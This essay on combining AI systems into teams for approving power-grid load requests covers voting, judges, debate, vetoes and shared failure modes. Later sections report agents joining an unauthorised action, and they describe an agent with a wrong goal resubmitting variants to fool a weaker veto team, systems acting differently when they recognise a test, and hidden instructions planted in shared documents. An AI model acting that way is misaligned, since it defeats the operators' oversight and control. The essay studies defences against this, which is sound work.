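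The small weights on difference suited this pool, in which the most accurate models also tended to be the most alike. An operator with a few candidates doesn't need the score, because they can easily test every possible team on past requests. With 40 candidates there are 9,880 teams of three and 658,008 teams of five, so a quick search is more useful.

### Votes and judges

A majority vote is easy to run and hard for one bad member to sway. The log-odds weights improve on it when some members are much more accurate than others. Both rules treat the members' errors as independent, so they give too much combined weight to two systems that almost always fail together.

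Members can also state their confidence, and their votes can be weighted by it. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment that compared equal votes, votes weighted by raw confidence, and votes weighted by calibrated confidence, which is adjusted to match how often each agent was actually right. Calibrated weighting worked slightly better than the other two. Calibration matters because an agent that claims 99% confidence in everything should not outvote a more cautious one.

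A *judge* reads the members' answers and chooses one. Unlike a vote, this can rescue a correct minority, but only if the judge can recognise a better answer. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe the condition with a simple formula. Let M be the members' average quality, O the quality of always picking the best answer, and B the quality of the best single model. A judge's skill, s, is 0 if it does no better than a random choice and 1 if it always picks the best answer. If quality rises in proportion to skill, the team beats the single model when

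s > (B − M)/(O − M)

Adding a weak member lowers M, which makes the judge's task harder, but can raise O if that member is sometimes the only one with a good answer.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested several teams on 42 open-ended tasks in areas such as coding, ethics and summarisation. They compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus. In some teams, a panel of three other models chose the answer. In another, the members voted for the best of their own answers. In the last, one model combined all the answers into a new one. A win rate of 50% means the team did no better than Opus alone.

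| Team and rule | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro; panel chooses | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku; panel chooses | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Three copies of Opus; panel chooses | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro; members vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro; one model blends | 17.9% | 31.2% |

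The original comparison was unfair to Opus because the models that chose the winning answer also judged it against Opus's. A panel that prefers a certain style would choose answers in that style and then rate them highly. The figures from two independent judges are a better guide, although no people rated the answers. These judges ranked the arrangements in almost the same order but found much smaller differences between them.

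Surprisingly, the team did better when Claude Haiku, a weaker model, replaced GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise. They call the finding exploratory because they had not planned the comparison. The swap also removed GPT-5.4 and left the team with two models from the same company, so Haiku's weakness may not be the cause. The operator could test the idea cheaply, but shouldn't weaken a team based on this result.

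The blended answers did badly, which may help explain why earlier experiments with mixtures of models had conflicting results. Blending can weaken the best answer or combine parts that do not fit together. In an approval decision, the equivalent of blending is a compromise. If one member wants to approve the full load and another wants to send a crew first, approving half the load may satisfy both but still burn out the line.

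### How discussion destroys independence

Team members can also read one another's answers and revise their own. Ferreira and colleagues credit Du and colleagues with introducing this kind of debate between language models in 2023. Du and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies when several copies debated. A debate also produces more answers than a single attempt, so the improvement may come from the extra answers rather than the exchange.

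Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by taking a majority vote among five copies of a small model before and after discussion. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's comparison showed, discussion lowered the vote's average accuracy. The largest loss was in arithmetic, where a vote among copies of Qwen2.5-7B was right 99% of the time before discussion but only 67% after five rounds in which every copy read every other copy's answers. Many copies must have abandoned correct answers during discussion. Discussion helped slightly on some tests, including medical questions answered by Qwen.

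Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical model, which works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of five reasoners has an urn with seven balls marked "right" and three marked "wrong". Each draws a ball to decide its answer, so each is right 70% of the time. Everyone then adds one ball to their own urn for each of the five answers, including their own. On average, 3.5 of the five answers are right, so the expected share of "right" balls is

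(7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5) = 0.7

The share rises in some debates and falls in others, but its expected value never changes. Such a process is called a *martingale*. In this model, therefore, no number of discussion rounds raises the reasoners' expected accuracy.

Discussion makes the majority vote less accurate, even though each reasoner is still right 70% of the time on average. Before discussion, a majority of the five is right 83.7% of the time. After one round, all five urns contain the same new balls, so an unlucky set of first answers makes everyone more likely to err on the same question, and a new vote is right only 82.6% of the time. If the reasoners are more impressionable and add ten balls for each answer instead of one, the figure falls to 78.0%.

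The model assumes that the reasoners start with identical beliefs, treat all answers as equally trustworthy, and respond only to each other's conclusions, not to the reasons behind them. These assumptions fit a poll better than an argument between experts. If one reasoner can prove its answer, or has a photograph of the corroded joint, the others should move towards the truth. Choi and colleagues also report that debate improved when they gave correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

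Ferreira and colleagues found that debaters changed from a wrong answer to a right one about twice as often as the reverse. Yet three copies of a model debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, while a vote among nine separate answers from the same model averaged 84.8%. Debate required processing 3.4 times as much text and took 1.6 times as long. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

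Debate had earlier scored 1.8 points below voting, partly because some debates were too long for the models' memory settings, so the models returned empty answers. Fixing this technical error reduced the gap to almost nothing.

The result was similar for teams of different models. Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three models debate, and compared each debate with a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. Teams of three strong models reached 93.7%, three middling models 87.0% and three weak ones 75.6%, so the members' strength mattered more than their variety. Some weaker teams still beat their best member by more than ten points on knowledge questions, but voting produced even larger gains in those cases.

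### How discussion suppresses expertise

Discussion can also fail when one member has much more information than the rest. Pappu and colleagues had teams of four models rank 15 items by their usefulness for surviving a crash on the Moon. Only one model in each team had NASA's reasoning about each item. That model alone had an average error of 14.8, measured as in the election task. The team's average error was 25.4, even though its members had been told which model was the expert and instructed to start from its ranking.

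The members tended to compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heater was unnecessary because spacesuits already control temperature. Another member accepted the point but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place to balance the two views. Teams whose members compromised more often fell further behind their expert, as did larger teams. According to Pappu and colleagues, human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

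Talking was not harmful by itself. When all four members had the expert information, the team's average error was 16.2, close to that of a single expert. Compromise also helped protect the team from sabotage. When one member tried to sabotage a discussion with the worst possible ranking, the team's result hardly suffered. But a team that can ignore a saboteur may also ignore its expert, because the expert, like the saboteur, disagrees with everyone else.

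These ranking tasks used older, inexpensive models. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger and more varied models on 100 questions from each of five tests, with four members and four rounds of discussion:

| Test | Average member | Best member | Vote only | Discussion, then vote | Same, with expert named | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 77.3% | 86.5% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
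| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 67.3% | 78.0% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.6% | 29.0% | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 73.5% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The teams always beat their average member, but they beat their best member only when the researchers named an expert, and then on four of the five tests. However, for each question the researchers named whichever model did best on it, which they could know only from the correct answers. An operator deciding a live request doesn't have those answers.

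### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares the team with. Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a perfect selector, which finds a right answer whenever any member has one. The teams were only one or two points behind their best member on four tests, a gap that could be due to chance with 100 questions, but they were 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. Du and colleagues compared debate with a single model, which is much easier to beat than a perfect selector.

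The members' relative ability also matters. Identical copies have no expert among them, so discussion mostly spreads whichever answer was common at the start. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 was right on 29% of questions and the other three models on 12.5% to 15%. A plain vote scored 14%, because the weaker models could keep GPT-5's answer from winning, while discussion scored 28%. Discussion did better than voting on all five of these tests, although it used many more calls to the models. Ferreira and colleagues controlled for this by giving the vote as many answers as the debate, and debate's advantage disappeared on their easier questions.

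Variety helps most when the team gives up little accuracy to get it. Aitchison and colleagues combined forecasters of nearly equal skill, so adding a model with different errors could help more than adding a slightly better one. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the models' individual accuracy ranged from about 30% to 92%, so replacing a weak model with a strong one usually helped more than any difference in their errors did.

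A vote needs answers that can match. Several systems can independently choose "reject", but no two will write the same essay on grid policy, so the members in Maryanskyy and colleagues' vote had to judge one another's essays. If all three prefer their own, the vote is tied and the winner is chosen at random. A separate judge makes more sense for such tasks, while a vote is a good starting point for approval decisions.

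### Choosing three of four candidates

Suppose the operator is replacing the three weaker systems and has four candidates. A, B and C are language models from different companies that all read the maintenance file. D is a simpler program that uses readings from sensors on the line. All four separately judge the same 1,000 past requests. A is wrong on 60, B on 70, C on 80 and D on 120.

The operator next counts how often each pair is wrong on the same request:

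| Pair | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| A and B | 40 |
| A and C | 42 |
| B and C | 46 |
| A and D | 12 |
| B and D | 14 |
| C and D | 16 |

The three language models share most of their errors, even though they come from different companies. D makes the most errors, but they are seldom the same as the language models' errors. The error correlation is 0.59 between A and B, but only 0.06 between A and D.

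A majority of three is wrong whenever at least two members are wrong. Adding up the three pairs counts a request three times if all three members are wrong on it, so the operator has to subtract two of those:

majority wrong = sum of the three pairs − 2 × all three wrong

| Team | Sum of pairs | All three wrong | Majority wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 128 | 34 | 60 | 94.0% |
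| A, B, D | 66 | 9 | 48 | 95.2% |
| A, C, D | 70 | 9 | 52 | 94.8% |
| B, C, D | 76 | 10 | 56 | 94.4% |

A, B and C, the three most accurate candidates, are no better together than A alone. Replacing C with D, the least accurate candidate, removes 12 errors. A, B and C would still have ranked highest on Teng and colleagues' score, with the weights from their experiment, because the drop in average accuracy outweighs the difference in errors. With only four possible teams, the operator can rely on a direct count of each team's errors instead.

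The operator now has to combine the verdicts of A, B and D. Their log-odds weights are 2.75, 2.59 and 1.99. Any two of these outweigh the third, so a weighted vote always gives the same result as a simple majority. Because A and B share errors, the operator should also check what happened whenever the members split:

| Split | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B against D | 103 | 31 |
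| A and D against B | 25 | 3 |
| B and D against A | 17 | 5 |

The majority was usually right in every kind of split, so a simple vote is the best rule based on these verdicts alone. The team corrected 17 errors made by A, its best member, but overturned five of A's correct verdicts. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 60.

A judge could do better still, because at least one member was right on 991 of the 1,000 requests. The team split on 184 requests, and the majority was right on 145 of those, or 79%. The operator could send these 184 requests to an engineer, who would have to pick the right side more than 79% of the time to improve on the vote. An engineer who was right 85% of the time would raise the team's accuracy to about 96.3%, while one who was right 75% of the time would lower it to 94.5%.

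The operator chose the best of four teams using the same requests that produced these figures, so part of the team's advantage may be luck. Before relying on the team, the operator should test it on another 1,000 requests without changing the members or the rule. Suppose A is wrong on 61 of the new requests and the team on 52. The team still beats its best member, but by less than before. The single agent, which is right 95% of the time, would make about 50 errors, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the team.

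## Setting who may act and finding the remaining single points of failure

The new team makes about as many errors as the operator's single agent, so the choice depends on which errors each makes and how much damage those errors do. The operator can change the team's mix of errors with an *approval rule*, which sets how many members must agree before more current goes through the line.

### How the approval rule changes the answer

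Suppose again that three systems err independently, each on 10% of dangerous requests and 10% of safe ones. The alternative is a single agent, stronger than any the operator has now, that errs on 1% of each.

| Who must approve | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| At least two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
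| The agent alone | 1% | 1% |

If any one system can approve a request, the operator blocks fewer safe requests than under unanimity but lets more dangerous ones through, because a request is stopped only when all three systems reject it. A majority vote does worse than the agent in both columns, so an operator who considers no other voting rule would choose the agent.

Unanimity can reverse that choice if burnt-out lines are costly enough. Let a false rejection cost 1 unit and a false approval L units, and suppose that half of all requests are dangerous. The average loss per request is then

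agent: 0.5 × (0.01 × L + 0.01)

all three: 0.5 × (0.001 × L + 0.271)

Let L be how many times as bad a burnt-out line is as a cold evening. The agent and the unanimous team have equal losses when 0.009 × L = 0.261, so L = 29. If L is 100, the agent loses 0.505 units per request and the team loses 0.186. If L is only 10, the agent loses 0.055 and the team loses 0.141.

The threshold also depends on how common dangerous requests are. If only one request in 20 is dangerous, there are 19 safe requests that could be wrongly rejected for each dangerous one, so the threshold rises to 19 × 29 = 551. An operator who knows the cost of a burnt-out line still cannot choose without knowing the share of dangerous requests.

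These figures still assume that the systems err independently. Suppose all three approve 2% of dangerous requests because the same thing misleads them, such as a record that lists an unfinished repair as complete. The unanimous team then approves 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 2.1% of dangerous requests, twice the agent's share, and still rejects 27.1% of safe ones. The agent is now better in both columns, so no value of L favours the team.

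Even a smaller shared weakness would remove the advantage. The break-even point is joint approval of about 0.9% of dangerous requests, and at 0.5% the team is better only if L is above 65. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.9%, the operator would have to run about 330 dangerous test requests without a single joint approval.

### Organisations that need one approval or all of them

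Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies and markets. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme ways to organise people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a *polyarchy*, any one of several decision makers can approve a project, much as an inventor turned down by one bank can try another. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs approval from each level in turn.

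If each decision maker approves a project with probability p, a pair accepts it with probability p² in a hierarchy, where both must approve, and 1 − (1 − p)² in a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. With decision makers who are right 90% of the time, the hierarchy accepts 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones. Because the polyarchy accepts more projects of both kinds, it suits settings where many projects are good and failures do little harm.

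A committee can also choose a level of consensus between these extremes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given the cost of evaluating projects. For the operator's three systems, the right level follows from the same odds that set the voting weights. If half of all requests are dangerous, two approvals and one rejection give odds of 9 to 1 that the request is safe, and three approvals give 729 to 1. The operator should approve only if the odds exceed L, so it should require a majority when L is between 1/9 and 9, and unanimity when L is between 9 and 729. Above 729, the operator would do better to reject every request, even those with three approvals.

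Adding members to a committee that must approve unanimously makes it reject more requests, both dangerous and safe. Five such systems would approve only 0.001% of dangerous requests but would reject 41% of safe ones. The operator can reduce the number of evaluations without changing the verdicts by asking the members in turn and stopping at the first rejection. With three members and equal numbers of safe and dangerous requests, this takes an average of 1.91 evaluations per request instead of three.

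### The unilateralist's curse

People who all want what is best for everyone can still do harm as a group if each of them is free to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers such a group, in which any member can start something that affects the others. If each member follows their own judgement, the group acts more often than it should.

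Suppose five engineers can each raise the load on a line, and doing so would cause a loss of 10 units. Each makes an independent, unbiased estimate of the value of raising it, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 10 units, and acts if the estimate is above zero. One engineer alone would raise the load 16% of the time. With five, at least one would do so 58% of the time, because the most optimistic engineer determines the outcome. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

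Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. The engineers could apply it by averaging their five estimates. The average would be above zero only 1.3% of the time, making the group much safer than a single engineer. If they cannot talk, each could act only if their own estimate is more than about 8 units above zero, which would bring the chance that anyone acts back down to 16%.

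*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of this principle, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support it. A principle that would have stopped many harmful acts might also have stopped useful ones that most people opposed at the time. This objection has less force for the operator, who can estimate both kinds of error from past requests and doesn't need one principle for all of history. The objection does apply to a rule that gives every member a veto, since the most pessimistic member then decides.

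Who can operate the controls matters more than the written rule. If three AI systems each have a password to the grid's control program, any one of them can raise the load, even if company policy requires all three to agree. To enforce unanimity, the control program must refuse any command that lacks all three approvals.

METR's investigation of August 2026 found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one unauthorised action in July. An operator therefore should not rely on copies to restrain one another just because there are many of them. But these agents were not there to check one another's decisions, so the case does not show how copies behave when they have that task and the power to block an action. About 500 did not join, so similar agents do not always act alike. If each had voted as it acted, a majority rule would have allowed the action and a unanimity rule would have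 blocked it. However, the agents that stayed out did not necessarily object, so we cannot assume that all 500 would have voted against it.

### What can still fail alone inside a team

The component that combines the answers is the easiest single point of failure to overlook, because it doesn't judge the requests itself. Suppose the vote-counting program wrongly reports unanimous approval on 0.5% of dangerous requests. False approvals under unanimity rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, so most of them now come from the counting program rather than the reasoners. The program also needs a rule for missing votes. If it counts a missing vote as approval and one system is offline, the other two approve 1% of dangerous requests, ten times as many as all three would. Counting a missing vote as refusal avoids this, but then an outage at one system stops every request.

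A shared data source can mislead members that share nothing else. Three systems from different companies will all underestimate the line's temperature if they rely on the same sensor and it reads low. The operator can find these shared sources by tracing each member's inputs back to their origin. Two weather services, for example, may both resell forecasts from a third.

A shared instruction can do the same damage even when every member follows it correctly. If the operator tells all three systems to treat a missing inspection date as a pass, they will all approve uninspected lines. An outsider could cause the same failure by hiding an instruction to approve in a document that all three read. Having two people write the members' instructions separately gives some protection against the operator's mistakes, and giving one member only the sensor readings protects that member from the hidden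 instruction.

Members that influence each other can fail together even when no component is faulty, and discussion is only one source of such influence. Suppose the second and third systems can see the first one's verdict, and each copies it half the time. All three then approve 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.0% of dangerous requests, about 30 times as many as when they judge separately, although the records would still show three signatures.

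The operator can look for these weaknesses in a rehearsal with the line disconnected. Someone makes each component in turn give the worst possible output while everything else works normally, then submits a dangerous request. If the control program would have raised the load, that component is a single point of failure. The rehearsal can include a false temperature reading, a missing vote, a wrong instruction and a deliberately mistaken first verdict. It covers only the components that somebody thought to list.

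### The Zurich and St. Gallen report

Insurers have begun to worry about the same hidden dependencies, because one failure that hits many customers at once can produce more claims than an insurer can absorb. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a joint report with Zurich Insurance Group, *The AI resilience challenge*, on weaknesses shared by AI systems that look independent. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes two ways losses can spread. In *concentration*, organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. In *correlation*, separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic, even if they have no common supplier and nothing has broken down.

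If one cloud company hosted all three of the grid operator's systems, an outage there would be a case of concentration. The operator would notice it at once, and if missing votes count as refusals, the outage would leave people cold but would not burn out the line. Correlation is more dangerous here because all three systems keep working and approve the same bad request. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) adds that the connection may emerge only from a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits across separate organisations, with no single malfunction to reveal it. An operator with one burnt-out line might blame bad luck until it compared records with nine others and found that the same systems had approved every failed request.

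The report also sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. As Cueto describes them, the zones are limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover, identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once, errors that are hard to understand and leave liability unclear, and systemic risks whose causes and scale nobody can determine in advance. Risks can move between zones as more companies adopt AI or as their controls improve. If twenty grid operators adopted the same agent, each might lose no more lines in an average year than before, but all twenty could lose one on the same cold evening, when repair crews and spare power would be scarce. Giving every operator the same team of three would not solve this problem.

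The evidence for these warnings is limited. The researchers interviewed 50 experts between July and September 2026, 36 of them Zurich executives. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that the insurer commissioned the study, and describes its claim that different AI products mostly rely on similar data, architectures and assumptions. Interviews can show that experts believe this but cannot measure how often such products fail together, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not try to measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. Its main example of a shared dependency, a faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, did not involve AI. Allianz Commercial (2026) also warns that many AI systems share the same language models, training data and data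 centres, but like Zurich, it sells insurance against the losses it describes. The measurements of language models choosing the same wrong answers are better evidence that AI errors are correlated.

Zurich's recommendations are useful to the operator whatever the true frequency. According to Cueto, they include mapping dependencies beyond direct suppliers, limiting what AI systems may do, and testing whether staff can override AI decisions or switch to an alternative. The 2024 outage suggests one more precaution, updating the team's members one at a time and comparing their verdicts on old requests before updating the next.

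Many companies already use one AI system to check another. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the research company GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Before adding a second system, a leader should test it on cases that the original system got wrong.

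### A strong proposer and a weaker team with a veto

The operator can also let the single agent propose actions and let the three weaker systems veto them. The table again covers the agent that errs 1% of the time, on the assumption that its errors are independent of the team's.

| Arrangement | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1% | 1% |
| All three systems must approve, no agent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
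| Agent, unless all three object | 0.27% | 1.1% |
| Agent, unless at least two object | 0.028% | 3.8% |
| Agent, unless anyone objects | 0.001% | 27.8% |

Requiring two objections for a veto is better than the unanimous team in both columns. If half of all requests are dangerous, it also beats the agent alone whenever a false approval is more than about 2.9 times as harmful as a false rejection. Requiring three objections is better still when a false approval is less than 11 times as harmful, and letting a single member veto a request makes sense only when it is more than 891 times as harmful.

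This arrangement is also less vulnerable to errors that the weaker systems share. Suppose all three again approve the same 2% of dangerous requests. With the two-objection veto, the share of dangerous requests approved rises only from 0.028% to 0.047%, because the agent must also wrongly approve the same request. The protection shrinks quickly if the same things mislead both the team and the agent. If all three systems share half of the agent's false approvals, 0.51% of dangerous requests get through. If they share all of them, the veto prevents no damage and only adds false rejections. The operator should therefore choose the team that best catches this agent's errors, even if another team would be more accurate on its own.

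A veto cannot correct the agent's mistake when it wrongly rejects a request, because the team has no proposal to consider and the city stays cold. A veto is also useful only where doing nothing is reasonably safe. If a refusal would cut the power to a hospital, the operator needs a fallback approved in advance, such as starting the hospital's own generators.

### Whether weaker reasoners can recognise a brilliant plan

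The main objection to this arrangement is that a brilliant plan and a mistaken one may look equally strange to a weaker reasoner. Suppose a fraction q of the agent's proposals are bad, and the team refuses a fraction c of the bad ones and a fraction f of the good ones. The veto reduces the average loss when

q × c × L > (1 − q) × f

where L is again the cost of carrying out a bad proposal, compared with 1 for refusing a good one. With q = 1%, c = 97.2% and f = 2.8%, the formula gives the threshold of 2.9 from the table. If the team refuses good and bad proposals equally often, c and f cancel and the threshold becomes (1 − q)/q = 99. At that point the team's judgement adds nothing, because an operator with such a high L would do even better to refuse every proposal.

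The objection gets stronger as the agent improves. If the same team checks an agent whose proposals are bad only 0.1% of the time, the threshold rises from 2.9 to 29. It would probably rise further, because a more capable agent is likely to produce more plans that the team misunderstands.

One reply is that some claims are much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The team can likewise test a switching plan in a network simulation without understanding how the agent found it.

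This reply applies only to what the check tests. The simulation can confirm that currents stay within their limits, but not that the limits are right for a corroded joint. It is also easier to check that a plan supplies the city than that it has no harmful side effects, because the second check has to include effects nobody has thought of. The operator can require the agent to present plans in a form the team can check, with each assumption listed separately, but some good plans may not fit that form.

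The team can also refuse any proposal it does not understand, but it then loses the benefit of the good ones. Suppose it cannot follow 20 of the agent's 100 proposals, and 1% of such proposals are bad. Refusing them all gives up 99 good plans for every bad one it stops, which is worthwhile only if L is above 99. If the agent can offer a simpler alternative that the team can confirm is safe, and that achieves 90% of the original plan's benefit, each refusal gives up only a tenth as much and the threshold falls to about 10.

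For ordinary work on the grid, a simpler plan will often be nearly as good. But a superintelligence might be most valuable for plans that no weaker reasoner could follow, so an operator who refuses them would lose much of its benefit. An operator who accepts them is trusting the agent alone in those cases, regardless of the approval rule.

### When the goal itself is wrong

The veto figures assume accidental errors, but an agent with a wrong goal can look for proposals that will fool the team. If two objections are needed to stop a dangerous plan, the team approves it 2.8% of the time. If the team's errors on each version were independent, an agent that could keep submitting slightly different versions would have a better than even chance of getting one approved within 25 attempts. The operator should therefore limit resubmissions, show the team every earlier refusal, and let the team collect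 its own evidence instead of relying on what the agent supplies.

A wrong goal shared by the whole team is harder to guard against, because voting does not remove it. Suppose training rewarded every member for keeping the power on and never counted damage to lines. All of them could notice the corroded joint, predict that it will fail, and still approve the request. A hundred members with this goal would give the same verdict as one. The shared goal is a common cause of failure, like a shared faulty sensor.

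Past requests may not reveal the problem if keeping the power on and protecting the line usually required the same decision. The operator can create test requests where the two goals conflict, such as one that would supply the city for an evening but certainly destroy the line. If every member approves such a request, that is strong evidence that they have the wrong goal, or at least the wrong instructions. Unanimous rejection would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

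Protection against a shared wrong goal has to come from outside the group that shares it. The operator could add an engineer who is responsible for the line's condition, or a system that other people trained for a different purpose. A simple relay could also cut the current when the line reaches a fixed temperature, even if every member has approved the load. Nobody can persuade a relay, but it can stick or read a faulty sensor, so it needs regular tests and its own thermometer.
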